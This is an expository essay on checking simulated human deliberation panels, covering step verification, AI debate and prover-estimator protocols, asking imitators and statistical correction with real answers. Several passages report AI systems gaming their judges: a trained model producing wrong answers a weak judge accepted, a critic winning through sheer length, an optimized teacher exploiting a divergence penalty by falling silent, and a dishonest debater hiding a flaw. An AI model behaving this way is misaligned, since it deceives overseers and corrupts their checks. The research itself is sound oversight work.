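| Chance that one answer is right | Lead required | Average votes per contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
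| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 44 | 220 |
| 51% | 437 | about 22,000 |

If simulated people are right less than 50% of the time, no amount of computation will remove the error. A designer who doesn't know whether they are right 60% or 40% of the time on moral questions can't tell whether more votes would help or harm. A few answers from real people could settle that, and would also add views that don't depend on any model's biases.

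## Can the intermediate conclusions be verified?

Simulated people who vote on a step can all make the same mistake. A designer can instead have someone outside the panel examine the reasons for each step before the panel goes on:

1. The panel writes the result of the step as a claim, together with the evidence and earlier claims that support it.
2. A checker decides whether those grounds are good enough. The checker may be a person, another AI system or an ordinary computer program.
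3. If the claim passes, it enters the record and later steps may use it.
4. If it fails, the panel redoes the step.

### What a check is worth

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of containing an error. The chance that 100 steps are all sound is then 0.99^100, or 37%. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the panel redoes those steps, only about 0.1% of the accepted steps contain an error, and the chance that all 100 are sound rises to about 90%.

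That is a good result if the errors the check misses are no more damaging than the ones it catches. Suppose a tenth of all errors would change the final conclusion, and the check catches 95% of the harmless errors but only 45% of the damaging ones. It still catches 90% of errors overall, but the chance of at least one damaging error in 100 steps falls only from 10% to 5%. A check that caught 90% of both kinds would have reduced it to 1%. Such a gap is realistic because a misquoted number is easier to spot than a bad assumption that everyone shares.

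Redoing failed steps also gives false claims more chances to pass. If the panel keeps making new arguments for a false claim, and each has a one in ten chance of passing, the claim has a 52% chance of passing within seven attempts and a 90% chance within 22. Designers should therefore limit the number of attempts and record the failures.

In the two-number model, catching nine errors in ten cuts the per-step error b to about a tenth. If old errors keep growing, this only delays large drift. A checker who assumes the earlier record is correct will approve a valid inference from a false premise, so the carry-over factor doesn't change. To reduce it, the checker has to retest old claims.

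### Four kinds of claim

How well a conclusion can be checked depends on what the panel is claiming. An argument for banning sport fishing could include all of the following claims.

| Kind of claim | Example | Available test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Injured fish behave differently after a painkiller | Experiments and published data |
| Logical or mathematical | If a lake holds 500 fish and anglers injure 40%, they injure 200 | Proof or recalculation |
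| Prediction about people | Most anglers would accept a ban after a month of discussion | Hold the discussion with real anglers |
| Value judgement | A fish's pain matters more than an angler's enjoyment | Someone's considered endorsement |

Each test has limits. A simulated panel can't run a new experiment on fish by thinking, so it must wait for real-world results or rely on existing data. A valid proof shows only that the conclusion follows from its premises. Real anglers can test a prediction about next month but not one about the next century.

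Endorsement may be the only test for the value judgement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) includes subjective value judgements among the tasks with no available ground truth. In a simulated deliberation, such a judgement also implies a prediction that the real people would endorse it after long reflection. Nobody can observe whether they would, so the checker has to ask people alive today, who may be poor judges of conclusions they haven't reasoned towards themselves.

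Many steps mix several kinds of claim. For example, whether a fish's response to painkillers shows that it feels pain depends partly on what counts as pain. Designers should have the panel split such steps into separate claims where it can, because a conclusion that depends on nine verified facts and one untested value judgement is no more reliable than that judgement.

### People who each see one step

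Ought (2020), the organization behind the puzzle relay, tested whether people can judge an argument when each sees only a small part of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then argued for the claim with sub-claims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

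Each participant saw one step of the argument without reading the review. The step was either a sub-claim with its quotations or the main claim with its sub-claims, and the participant rated from 0% to 100% how likely the claim was to be true based on that evidence. At least four people rated each step, and the whole argument failed if any step had a low combined rating.

Participants who saw only the main claim were guessing, and their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims. With arguments of about four steps, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. That is promising, but Ought chose the rule for combining ratings after seeing the data. The best rule was close to trusting the most sceptical person on each step. Using the median rating and a higher pass mark lowered accuracy from 69% to 55%, hardly better than chance. Single-step arguments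 did nearly as well as the longer ones, so the experiment does not show that splitting an argument further helps.

Even the best rule rejected more than half of the true claims. If the rejections were independent, judges rejected about one sound step in five. An argument with 100 sound steps would then almost never pass, unless the panel could repair the rejected steps.

Ought also studied the mistakes under a more moderate rule, under which nine false claims were accepted. In eight of these cases, judges didn't notice that some of the evidence was missing. In one, the conclusion was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert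 could see the gap but couldn't explain it, because experts in that role could reply only with quotations. A simulated panel could similarly forget about the people who live by fishing, and every step it did write down might still pass.

True claims often failed because the evidence was indirect. For example, a reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film innovative without calling it innovative, and no short quotation conveys the overall effect. Moral views can also rest on many small considerations, none convincing alone.

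These results are exploratory. Ought's own staff wrote the arguments and picked claims that suited short ones.

### Step-by-step checking in mathematics

Developers of reasoning models face a similar choice between grading a final answer and grading the steps that led to it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recounts that step grading developed mainly in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, a collection of step grades, and showed that training on such grades can improve mathematical reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that step grades are harder to collect and, if the grading rule is poor, easier for models to exploit. A panel should not check its own conclusions because language models, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), cannot reliably correct their own reasoning without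 outside feedback.

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had an AI system expand each step of a proof in detail and label every statement it used as coming from the proof itself, outside literature or basic background knowledge. A proof passed only if the system could justify every step in this way. The test set had 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged, ten of them invalid. Checking each proof as a whole caught eight of the invalid proofs, and checking step by step caught all ten. The two that the whole-proof check missed presented false mathematics in a rigorous-looking form.

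The stricter method also failed to verify three of the eleven valid proofs. One of these relied on a convention that specialists take for granted but the system did not assume. The exact rates mean little because the test involved only 21 proofs and a single researcher, but larger tests have found the same trade-off.

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on competition proofs that human experts had graded. They scored each model by averaging its success rates at accepting correct proofs and rejecting flawed ones. The models' mean scores across three sets of instructions ranged from 77% to 88%. Instructions to check strictly step by step made models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27.3%. The researchers suggest that a model working this way may miss how the proof's overall structure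 resolves an apparent problem in one step.

The models also missed errors in ways that matter for deliberation. Sometimes they repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, and sometimes they supplied a missing argument themselves and approved the proof as if the argument had been there. Naik and colleagues used this second tendency to catch errors by telling a model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. With a set of 12 different instructions, one small model found 137 of 140 errors, compared with 108 using the strictest single instruction. But some of these instructions led it to reject over a third of correct proofs, so a usable checker had to combine several judgements.

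Developers can also train a verifier to avoid both accepting incorrect steps and rejecting correct ones. For a proof that contains an error, *LeanPRM* (2026) bases most of the verifier's reward on the share of correct steps it labels correct multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect. A verifier that labels every step correct, or every step incorrect, gets zero for that part of the reward.

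Intermediate conclusions are easier to verify in mathematics because experts agree on what makes a proof valid. An argument about fish relies far more on unstated assumptions, and people may disagree about which ones are reasonable.

### Debate as a way to check long arguments

It would take a person 667,000 hours to check the four million contributions in a simulated century at ten minutes each. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a method that would leave much less to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, doing most of the searching for errors, and a human or a weaker AI system decides which is right.

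Suppose the panel concludes that sport fishing should be illegal. A critic disputes the sub-claim that fish suffer for hours after release. The panel defends it with ten studies, and the critic replies that the fish in one of them were already ill. The judge then only has to check whether the fish in that study were ill. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones, seven rounds of challenge and defense are enough to narrow an argument with four million parts to one.

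*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this saving by counting how many bits of the debate a judge must read to decide correctly. It shows that this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a calculation by a circuit with four million logic gates, the judge must read at most about 25 bits. The theorem applies to well-defined calculations and counts only the judge's reading. It doesn't measure how hard the debaters must work to find the right place to look, which turned out to be a serious difficulty.

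### When nobody can find the flaw

Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. A debater can break an easy question into sub-claims so difficult that neither side can find the false one, even though both know it exists.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to show how a false argument can have a flaw that is hard to locate. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, splits the numbers below x into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows this is false but has to guess which range to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits that range into ten more, and the honest debater has to guess again. After seven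 rounds, the honest debater has almost certainly ended up in a range with no factor, so the dishonest debater's final claim, which the judge sees, is true.

A simulated panel could produce such an argument without meaning to deceive anyone. A critic may have good evidence that the panel's view of fish is wrong and still be unable to say which of a thousand claims about nerves and behaviour caused the error. The same problem arose in Barnes's experiments with human debaters.

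The 2025 protocol changes the critic's job from finding the flaw to estimating where it might be:

1. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and breaks it into sub-claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, assigns probabilities to the sub-claims.
3. Alice chooses one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They continue with that sub-claim in the same way.
4. At the end, a human judges one small claim. Alice gains if Bob was wrong in the direction she named and loses if he was wrong in the other.

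Alice also scores more if Bob's opening estimate favours her answer, and she can win points whenever his estimates for the parts don't fit his estimate for the whole. In the prime number case, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a given factor. If Alice can't find the factor either, she can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, and she gains almost nothing by lying.

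Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can secure a minimum reward against any Bob if she knows the answers to her own sub-claims and her argument is stable. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who can keep her average reward low with not much more computing power than she has. This second guarantee doesn't require stability.

An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A conclusion that holds if at least two of three separate arguments are right has ρ = 1.5. A conclusion that needs the support of a majority of studies, and has the support of two thirds of them, has ρ = 4. But a conclusion that needs all of its 100 sub-claims to be right has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can add up to certain failure.

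The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't tell them from obfuscated ones. This severely restricts a long deliberation, in which each year's thinking builds on the last. A designer could respond by making the panel support each major conclusion in several separate ways.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it could fail on the question that matters most. It treats the human's judgement of the final small claim as the truth, so if people today are wrong about a basic moral point, even a perfect debate will repeat their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also found that the proof's original definition of stability was faulty, and published a corrected theorem in July 2026.

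*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed the restriction to averages with a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a part at random to examine, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her, but fewer than half do. At least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking a false one. If she had claimed the support of only 50 studies, a single false claim could overturn the result, and Bob could reject the argument as too sensitive.

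Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d in an argument with d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 repeated debates give a 95% chance of catching the lie. Checking every claim individually would mean checking almost a million. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only information about how people judge is the answers they give.

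### How well do real judges do?

Several experiments have compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. A panel that presents its own conclusions to reviewers is in the adviser's position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that many human errors with a single adviser arise because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence.

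Debate has generally helped human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. About half the participants started with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference.

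That is an improvement, but 57.6% is only slightly better than guessing. If a judge were right that often about both sound and unsound steps, checking would raise the chance that 100 steps are all sound from 37% to only 48%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussing the question before answering did not raise it further.

Results for AI judges are less consistent. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could have been chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its tests on programming and logic puzzles, debate helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing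 wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and judges tended to summarize its claims without checking them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two AI advisers who work through their differences step by step instead of competing. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

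All these experiments used questions with known answers, because nobody could have scored the judges otherwise. They give some reason to use a critic to check a panel's factual claims, but no direct evidence on whether a critic would help check its value judgements.

### Time, false alarms and easy conclusions

Automatic checks mainly require computation. If twelve model calls check each contribution, as in Naik and colleagues' combined checker, the checking may well take more computation than the deliberation. Debates also take people's time. At 15 minutes per human judgement, the 190 debates in the example above take about 48 hours for one conclusion. Seven levels instead of three would require about 49,000 debates and 12,000 hours. That is much less time than reading the whole century would take, but it checks only one conclusion.

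False alarms add computation because the panel has to redo sound work. If a checker rejects 27% of sound steps, as Sun's system did with whole proofs, the panel needs about 1.4 attempts per step. This is manageable if the rejections are random. It is worse if the checker rejects the same sound step every time because it doesn't recognize the assumption behind it, as happened with the specialists' convention in Sun's test. Then the panel can never reach a conclusion that depends on that assumption.

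Checking each step favours conclusions that are easy to verify. Suppose the panel has two equally good lines of argument about fishing, each with ten steps. One relies on counts of nerve cells and deaths, and each step has a 95% chance of passing. The other concerns what kind of relationship people should have with wild animals, and each step has an 80% chance of passing. If the panel drops a line after its first failure, the first line has about a 60% chance of surviving and the second about 11%. Over many questions, the panel's ethics would shift towards whatever is easy to measure. Every deliberator would share this error, and the record would contain only verified steps.

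Training the panel to pass its checks makes this pressure stronger. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its score kept rising while its accuracy fell. Training a critic alongside the model kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points. But in early trials the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length, because the judge scored longer critiques as better. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but left less room for subtle objections.

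Designers can reduce the pressure by distinguishing refuted claims from those that nobody has managed to verify. Sun's system marks a step as flawed only if it identifies a specific error, and otherwise leaves the step open. A panel could keep exploring its open claims about wild animals, but label everything that depends on them as unverified.

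## Can the simulation tell when it needs to ask a real person?

Unverified claims are not all equally doubtful. A simulation may have good grounds for predicting that a particular woman would accept that fish feel pain, and almost none for predicting how she would weigh that pain against the livelihoods of people who fish. If it can tell the two cases apart, it can save her time for the second. Uncertainty tracking works like this:

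1. At each step, the simulation estimates how far its answer might be from what the real person would think.
2. It adds this to the uncertainty carried over from earlier steps.
3. When the total passes a limit, it asks a real person, or stops if nobody can answer.
4. After an answer, it lowers the total and continues.

The questions therefore come when the simulation is unsure and not on fixed dates, as scheduled checkpoints do.

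How a panel should add up its uncertainty depends on the carry-over factor. Suppose a panel expects each year to add an error of 0.01 and must keep its total drift within 0.2. If errors keep their size and all go in one direction, it should ask a real person in year 20. If their directions are random, it can wait until year 400. If old errors grow by 5% a year, it should ask in year 15. If it wrongly assumed constant errors in that case, it would wait until year 20, when its drift would be 0.33.

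### An imitator that asks with its leftover probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) contains the strongest theoretical result on this control. Its program starts out ignorant, acts in a world that never resets, and learns from a human demonstrator along the way. Earlier theory assumed that a task restarts, so a program could learn from many complete runs. The paper's setting better suits a century of reflection, because nobody has a complete demonstration of one.

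The program keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight for how plausible it is. At each step it does the following:

1. It selects the top models. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer chooses.
2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any top model gives.
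3. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.
4. If it asked, it uses the answer to update the weights.

Suppose three top models predict whether the woman would say that fish pain matters. They give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and "no" the remainder. The lowest probabilities are 0.3 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", which add up to 0.4, so the program answers for her 40% of the time and asks her 60% of the time. If all three models had given "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4, the lowest probabilities would add up to 1 and the program would never ask her, because it asks when its models disagree about her, not when she is undecided.

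Let w be the weight that the true model of the demonstrator has at the start, A the number of possible actions, and θ(t) the probability of asking at step t. The first theorem limits the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities:

E[θ(1)³ + θ(2)³ + …] ≤ s, where s = A × (24/w + 12)/α³.

By the second theorem, the true model stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If it does, the program's own probabilities also converge to the demonstrator's.

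The final theorem concerns bad events. Suppose that some event would happen within t steps with probability p if the demonstrator always acted. The probability that it happens with the program acting, while the true model stays among the top ones, is at most

t²s / (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³, where x = t²s/(27p).

As p approaches zero, so does this bound. Events that the person would have made extremely unlikely therefore remain unlikely.

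In practice, the guarantee covers only actions the person would never take. Suppose there are two possible actions, with w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, so that the true model has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping out. Then s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵, and over just 100 steps, the bound falls below 1 only if p is less than about one in 10^1,580,000. A simpler argument already covers actions the person would never take, because the true model gives them a probability of zero and the program uses the lowest probability available.

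Cohen and colleagues also ran a small example in which the program did far better than its guarantees. A travel agent picks restaurants for three clients by deciding on four features, such as whether the restaurant needs a Michelin star. Her choices are partly random, and the program considers about half a million models of her. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a request. The program asked the agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. But the program's models included the agent's true one, and her habits never changed.

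### A finite sum still allows endless questions

The first theorem forces the asking rate towards zero but doesn't limit the total number of questions. For example, if θ(t) falls as t^(−0.34), its cube falls as t^(−1.02), so the sum of the cubes is finite even though the sum of the rates is infinite. The table compares three asking rates that the theorem allows, assuming the pace of the Korean discussions, at which a simulated century contains about four million contributions.

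| Asking rate at step t | Questions in a million steps | Questions in a simulated century |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−0.34) | about 14,000 | about 34,500 |
| t^(−0.5) | about 2,000 | about 4,000 |
| 1/t | 14 | 16 |

With s at 4.8 × 10¹⁵, the theorem doesn't rule out a question at each of the four million steps. A designer can't reduce s by much without accepting more risk. Making α ten times smaller cuts the chance of losing the true model to a tenth but raises s a thousandfold.

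Cohen and his co-authors suggest starting with a long run of questions. If most of the wrong models disagree with the demonstrator early on, the true model's weight rises quickly, and the bounds improve. This doesn't help with wrong models that agree with her for years and then diverge, and those are the ones that matter most for a long deliberation.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the true demonstrator is on the list of models, and they don't cover a list that contains only a close approximation. Cohen and colleagues accept that this assumption is often unrealistic and name it as a main weakness, along with the need to choose α well without knowing w. Language models that stand in for people don't have those people's memories, so perhaps no setting of such a model matches the person exactly.

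The computation must also be feasible. In principle the list can include every program that runs within a given time limit, but nobody could work through such a list, and no one has found a practical approximation.

The person must be available at any step and answer as the demonstrator would in that situation. In year 60, the person would have to read a record of sixty simulated years and write the next contribution. The theorem on bad events also requires that nobody treats an action differently because the program chose it. A reader who distrusts passages because a machine wrote them would break this condition.

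### Optimizing on top of an imitator

Designers may want a panel to do more than imitate people. They might reward it for reaching agreement or passing its checks, and penalize it for straying too far from what the simulated people would say. Developers train chatbots in a similar way. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why the penalty can fail if the imitator doesn't ask for help.

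Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far an optimized system strays from the imitator. A system that always does something the imitator would do once in 22,000 runs has a divergence of about 10. In a new situation, an ordinary imitator that weighs all its models lacks the evidence to rule out some behaviour the person would never show, so it must give that behaviour a small probability. The optimizer can exploit this by choosing the behaviour far more often.

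The 2024 paper proves that after any unprecedented event, some policy gets close to the maximum reward while diverging from the imitator by only a limited amount. That limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that can describe the reward and the event, and doesn't depend on how good the person's behaviour was. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and this happens extraordinarily slowly. A panel that has deliberated for decades will meet such events all the time.

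In one experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The optimized teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral. The divergence limit of 20 applied to the whole conversation, so the teacher could use part of it to switch to silence and then stay silent with almost no further divergence. A separate model judged the original teacher better in 89% of comparisons. The experiment shows how little divergence an optimizer needs to abandon human behaviour, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory, since silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

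Cohen and colleagues propose using the asking imitator instead. While the true model is among its top models, it never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any system that stays within a given divergence of the asking imitator therefore stays within the same divergence of the person. The drawback is that the system must ask or do nothing when no action qualifies. A group of trained models might approximate the list of top models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. Current language models share so many errors that this argument would be hard to make.

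### Can a language model's own confidence set off the question?

Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to use the confidence of the language model that plays the person. This works directly only if the model is well calibrated, meaning it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Suppose a panel must ask a real person once it expects to have made one mistake. If it estimates a 5% risk of a mistake at each step but the true risk is 25%, it will ask after 20 steps, having made about five mistakes.

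A gap of that size is realistic. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's next "like" in Luxembourgish data. One model was right 53.6% of the time, and its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points. A simple baseline that used only each person's past habits was right 59.0% of the time, with an average gap of 6 points. Giving every outcome a 50% chance would have scored better than the language model's probabilities.

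Stated confidence has similar faults. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) studied AI agents that must decide when to ask a user for clarification. Under all three methods tested, the agents' confidence was consistently higher than their success rate. The paper suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. It also cites a survey which found that confidence becomes more inflated as the model is given a longer record. A panel whose record grows for a century would therefore ask less often just as its situation became less familiar.

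The same agents' confidence was still useful for ranking. A designer with enough human time for 500 questions could ask them at the 500 steps where the panel is least sure, without having to trust the percentages themselves. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, a 2026 paper on dividing up human answers, instead uses past pairs of human and model answers to predict which new questions most need real respondents.

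### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction corrects overconfidence by using the model's record of past mistakes. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) describes the version for numerical answers:

1. The model gives a range for each of many questions whose true answers are known.
2. For each question, the designer measures how far the truth lay outside the range.
3. The designer widens every new range by enough to have covered the truth in, say, 90% of the earlier cases.

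Suppose a simulated person puts the moral weight of fish between 0.2 and 0.4. On 99 earlier questions with real answers, the 90th smallest miss was 0.15. Widening the range by 0.15 at each end gives 0.05 to 0.55, and the panel could ask the real person whenever a corrected range is wider than 0.3. The method guarantees that the corrected range has at least a 90% chance of containing the real answer, however badly calibrated the model was, provided that the new question and the old ones are exchangeable (roughly, that they could have come up in any order).

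The guarantee is an average over questions, so a method that covers 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones still reaches 90% overall if one question in ten is hard. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each question from a finite sample without strong assumptions.

A panel also breaks exchangeability, because its questions change over the decades and its members influence one another. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated models that were answering alone and found that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when the models saw peers unanimously give a wrong answer. Calibrating on the debates themselves should help. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) did this with a rule that acts when only one answer remains plausible and otherwise refers the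 question to a human. In 586 cases where the debating models had agreed on a wrong answer, the rule would have referred 81.9% to a human and acted on the wrong answer in the other 106 or so.

### Correcting many simulated answers with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference uses real answers to correct the average of many simulated ones. Let f be a simulated answer and Y the real answer of the same person. The estimate is

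average of f over everyone simulated + average of (Y − f) over the people actually asked.

Suppose 10,000 simulated people give fish an average weight of 0.50. The designer asks 200 of the real people they are modeled on, who average 0.31, while their simulated versions average 0.49. The correction is 0.31 − 0.49 = −0.18, so the estimate becomes 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32.

The simulated answers can also make the estimate more precise than the 200 real answers alone, but only if they predict how individuals differ. If they explain a share R² of the variation between people, adding them to n real answers can give the precision of up to n/(1 − R²) real answers. With R² = 0.10, 1,000 real answers can give the precision of up to about 1,111.

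*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) measured this gain for 83 outcomes from two large US surveys, one of opinions and one of health. Statistical models trained on survey data increased the effective number of respondents by about 7–12% when estimating averages, while the best language models added less than 3%. Language models were more useful for new questions. GPT-5 mini predicted how people rate their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 real answers.

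Digital twins built from hundreds of a person's answers are poor at predicting how that person will differ from others. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used the Twin-2K data for 12 behavioural experiments to test whether a twin could predict that its person would respond more or less strongly than others in the same condition. The median correlation was 0.028, and 10 of the 12 correlations were below 0.10. In one experiment, on how the wording of a choice affects decisions, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, but the correlation was 0.003. Even at the highest correlation, 0.26, twins could replace only about 7% of the real participants, which is not enough to make up for a study that was 10% short of people.

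Real answers were much better at correcting the average. In a second test, Wang and colleagues had models estimate how much US Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's hostility. The true exaggerations were between 24 and 38 points. Llama 3.1 8B was off by 75 points on average, and adding 500 real answers reduced the error to 6.6 points. Llama 4 Scout's error stayed near 29 points however many real answers they added.

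The researchers in this test calculated the correction in one group of people and applied it to predictions about another, whose real answers nobody had collected. They could therefore show agreement with the first group but not accuracy about the second. A designer who applies today's correction to a panel in year 60 has the same problem. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that even a small number of human responses can reduce the bias of simulated surveys. But those responses have to come from the people the survey is about, who in year 60 would be people who had reflected for sixty years.

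### How many people is a model worth?

Adding simulated people doesn't remove the errors they share, so a panel of 10,000 can produce a very narrow range around the wrong number. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) take questions with known human answers and increase the number of simulated respondents until the resulting ranges miss the human average too often. After an adjustment, that number of simulated respondents gives the size of the real sample that the model is equivalent to.

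On 385 questions about US social opinions, GPT-4o's simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 real people, the highest figure among the eight models tested. On school mathematics questions, where the models had to reproduce how often real pupils answer correctly, the figure was about 20 or fewer for every model. None of the eight is among today's strongest models, so the method matters more than these particular figures.

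A designer can use such a figure to set a minimum uncertainty. A random sample of 58 people gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, and a sample of 20 gives about 22. A panel that is only as informative as 58 people shouldn't report a margin narrower than 13 points, however many members it has. Huang and colleagues' guarantee holds on average over questions similar to those used for calibration, and a panel's later questions may be unlike any that people have answered.

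### A confidently wrong simulation never asks

Every method so far relies on some sign of doubt, such as disagreement between models or a poor record on similar questions. If all the models share a mistake, there may be no such sign. Suppose the woman would conclude that fish pain matters a great deal, but every top model gives a 98% chance that she would answer "no". The asking imitator then has no leftover probability, so it doesn't ask her. Because it updates its weights only when it asks, it never learns that it was wrong. The theorems rule this out by assuming that the true model is on the list, but a designer can't check that assumption.

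Designers can also put randomly chosen questions to real people, however confident the simulation is. If 300 random questions turn up no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. Random checks catch common errors, but a 1% error rate across four million contributions would still mean 40,000 mistakes. Designers can also add models with very different leanings, which should create more disagreement and so prompt more questions. Both remedies seem essential because neither depends on the simulation's confidence being accurate.

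The second difficulty is that no living person knows what they would think after a simulated century. If the panel in year 60 asks the woman whether fish pain matters, she can only give the view she holds today or her reaction to a record she has just read. Treating either as the correct answer would pull the panel back towards her present opinions and lower its reported uncertainty without good reason.

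She can answer a smaller question, such as whether she might take the next step, or which of two continuations she would trust more. The asking imitator needs only answers of this kind, because it asks what to do next and never what the deliberation should conclude. But as with a chain of delegates, a long series of acceptable steps can lead to a conclusion she would reject.

Designers can also increase the simulation's estimated uncertainty as it moves further from anything people have actually done. If they compare simulated and real groups over the first month, they can project how the gap will grow. Suppose the typical gap is 0.10 after a month and doubles with every tenfold increase in time. It would reach 0.2 after ten months and about 0.85 after a century, when the simulation would be almost uninformative. With a limit of 0.2, the panel would have to stop within its first year. The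 projection might be wrong, but it is better than trusting a model's confidence in year 60, and it doesn't require anyone to know the answer in advance.

### The cost in questions and halted deliberations

At an asking rate of t^(−0.34), the panel would ask about 1,650 questions in its first simulated year and 230 in its hundredth. If each of the century's 34,500 questions took two hours to read and answer, people would spend 69,000 hours on them, more than three times as long as on the ten-yearly checkpoints in the earlier example. The delay could be a bigger problem, since the questions alone would take 94 years if the panel waited a day for each answer, and almost eight years even if someone were ready to start immediately at any hour.

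While waiting for a person's answer, the panel could explore both possible answers. This reduces the delay but takes more computation, because each unanswered yes-or-no question doubles the number of branches, so ten questions produce 1,024 branches.

No one will be able to answer some of the panel's questions. If the panel has a 2% chance each year of meeting such a question and having to stop, it has only a 13% chance of completing a century. Stopping would also bias its work towards familiar questions, much as step-by-step checks favour conclusions that are easy to verify. The panel could instead leave the question for people who have had more time to think, and carry on with whatever doesn't depend on it.
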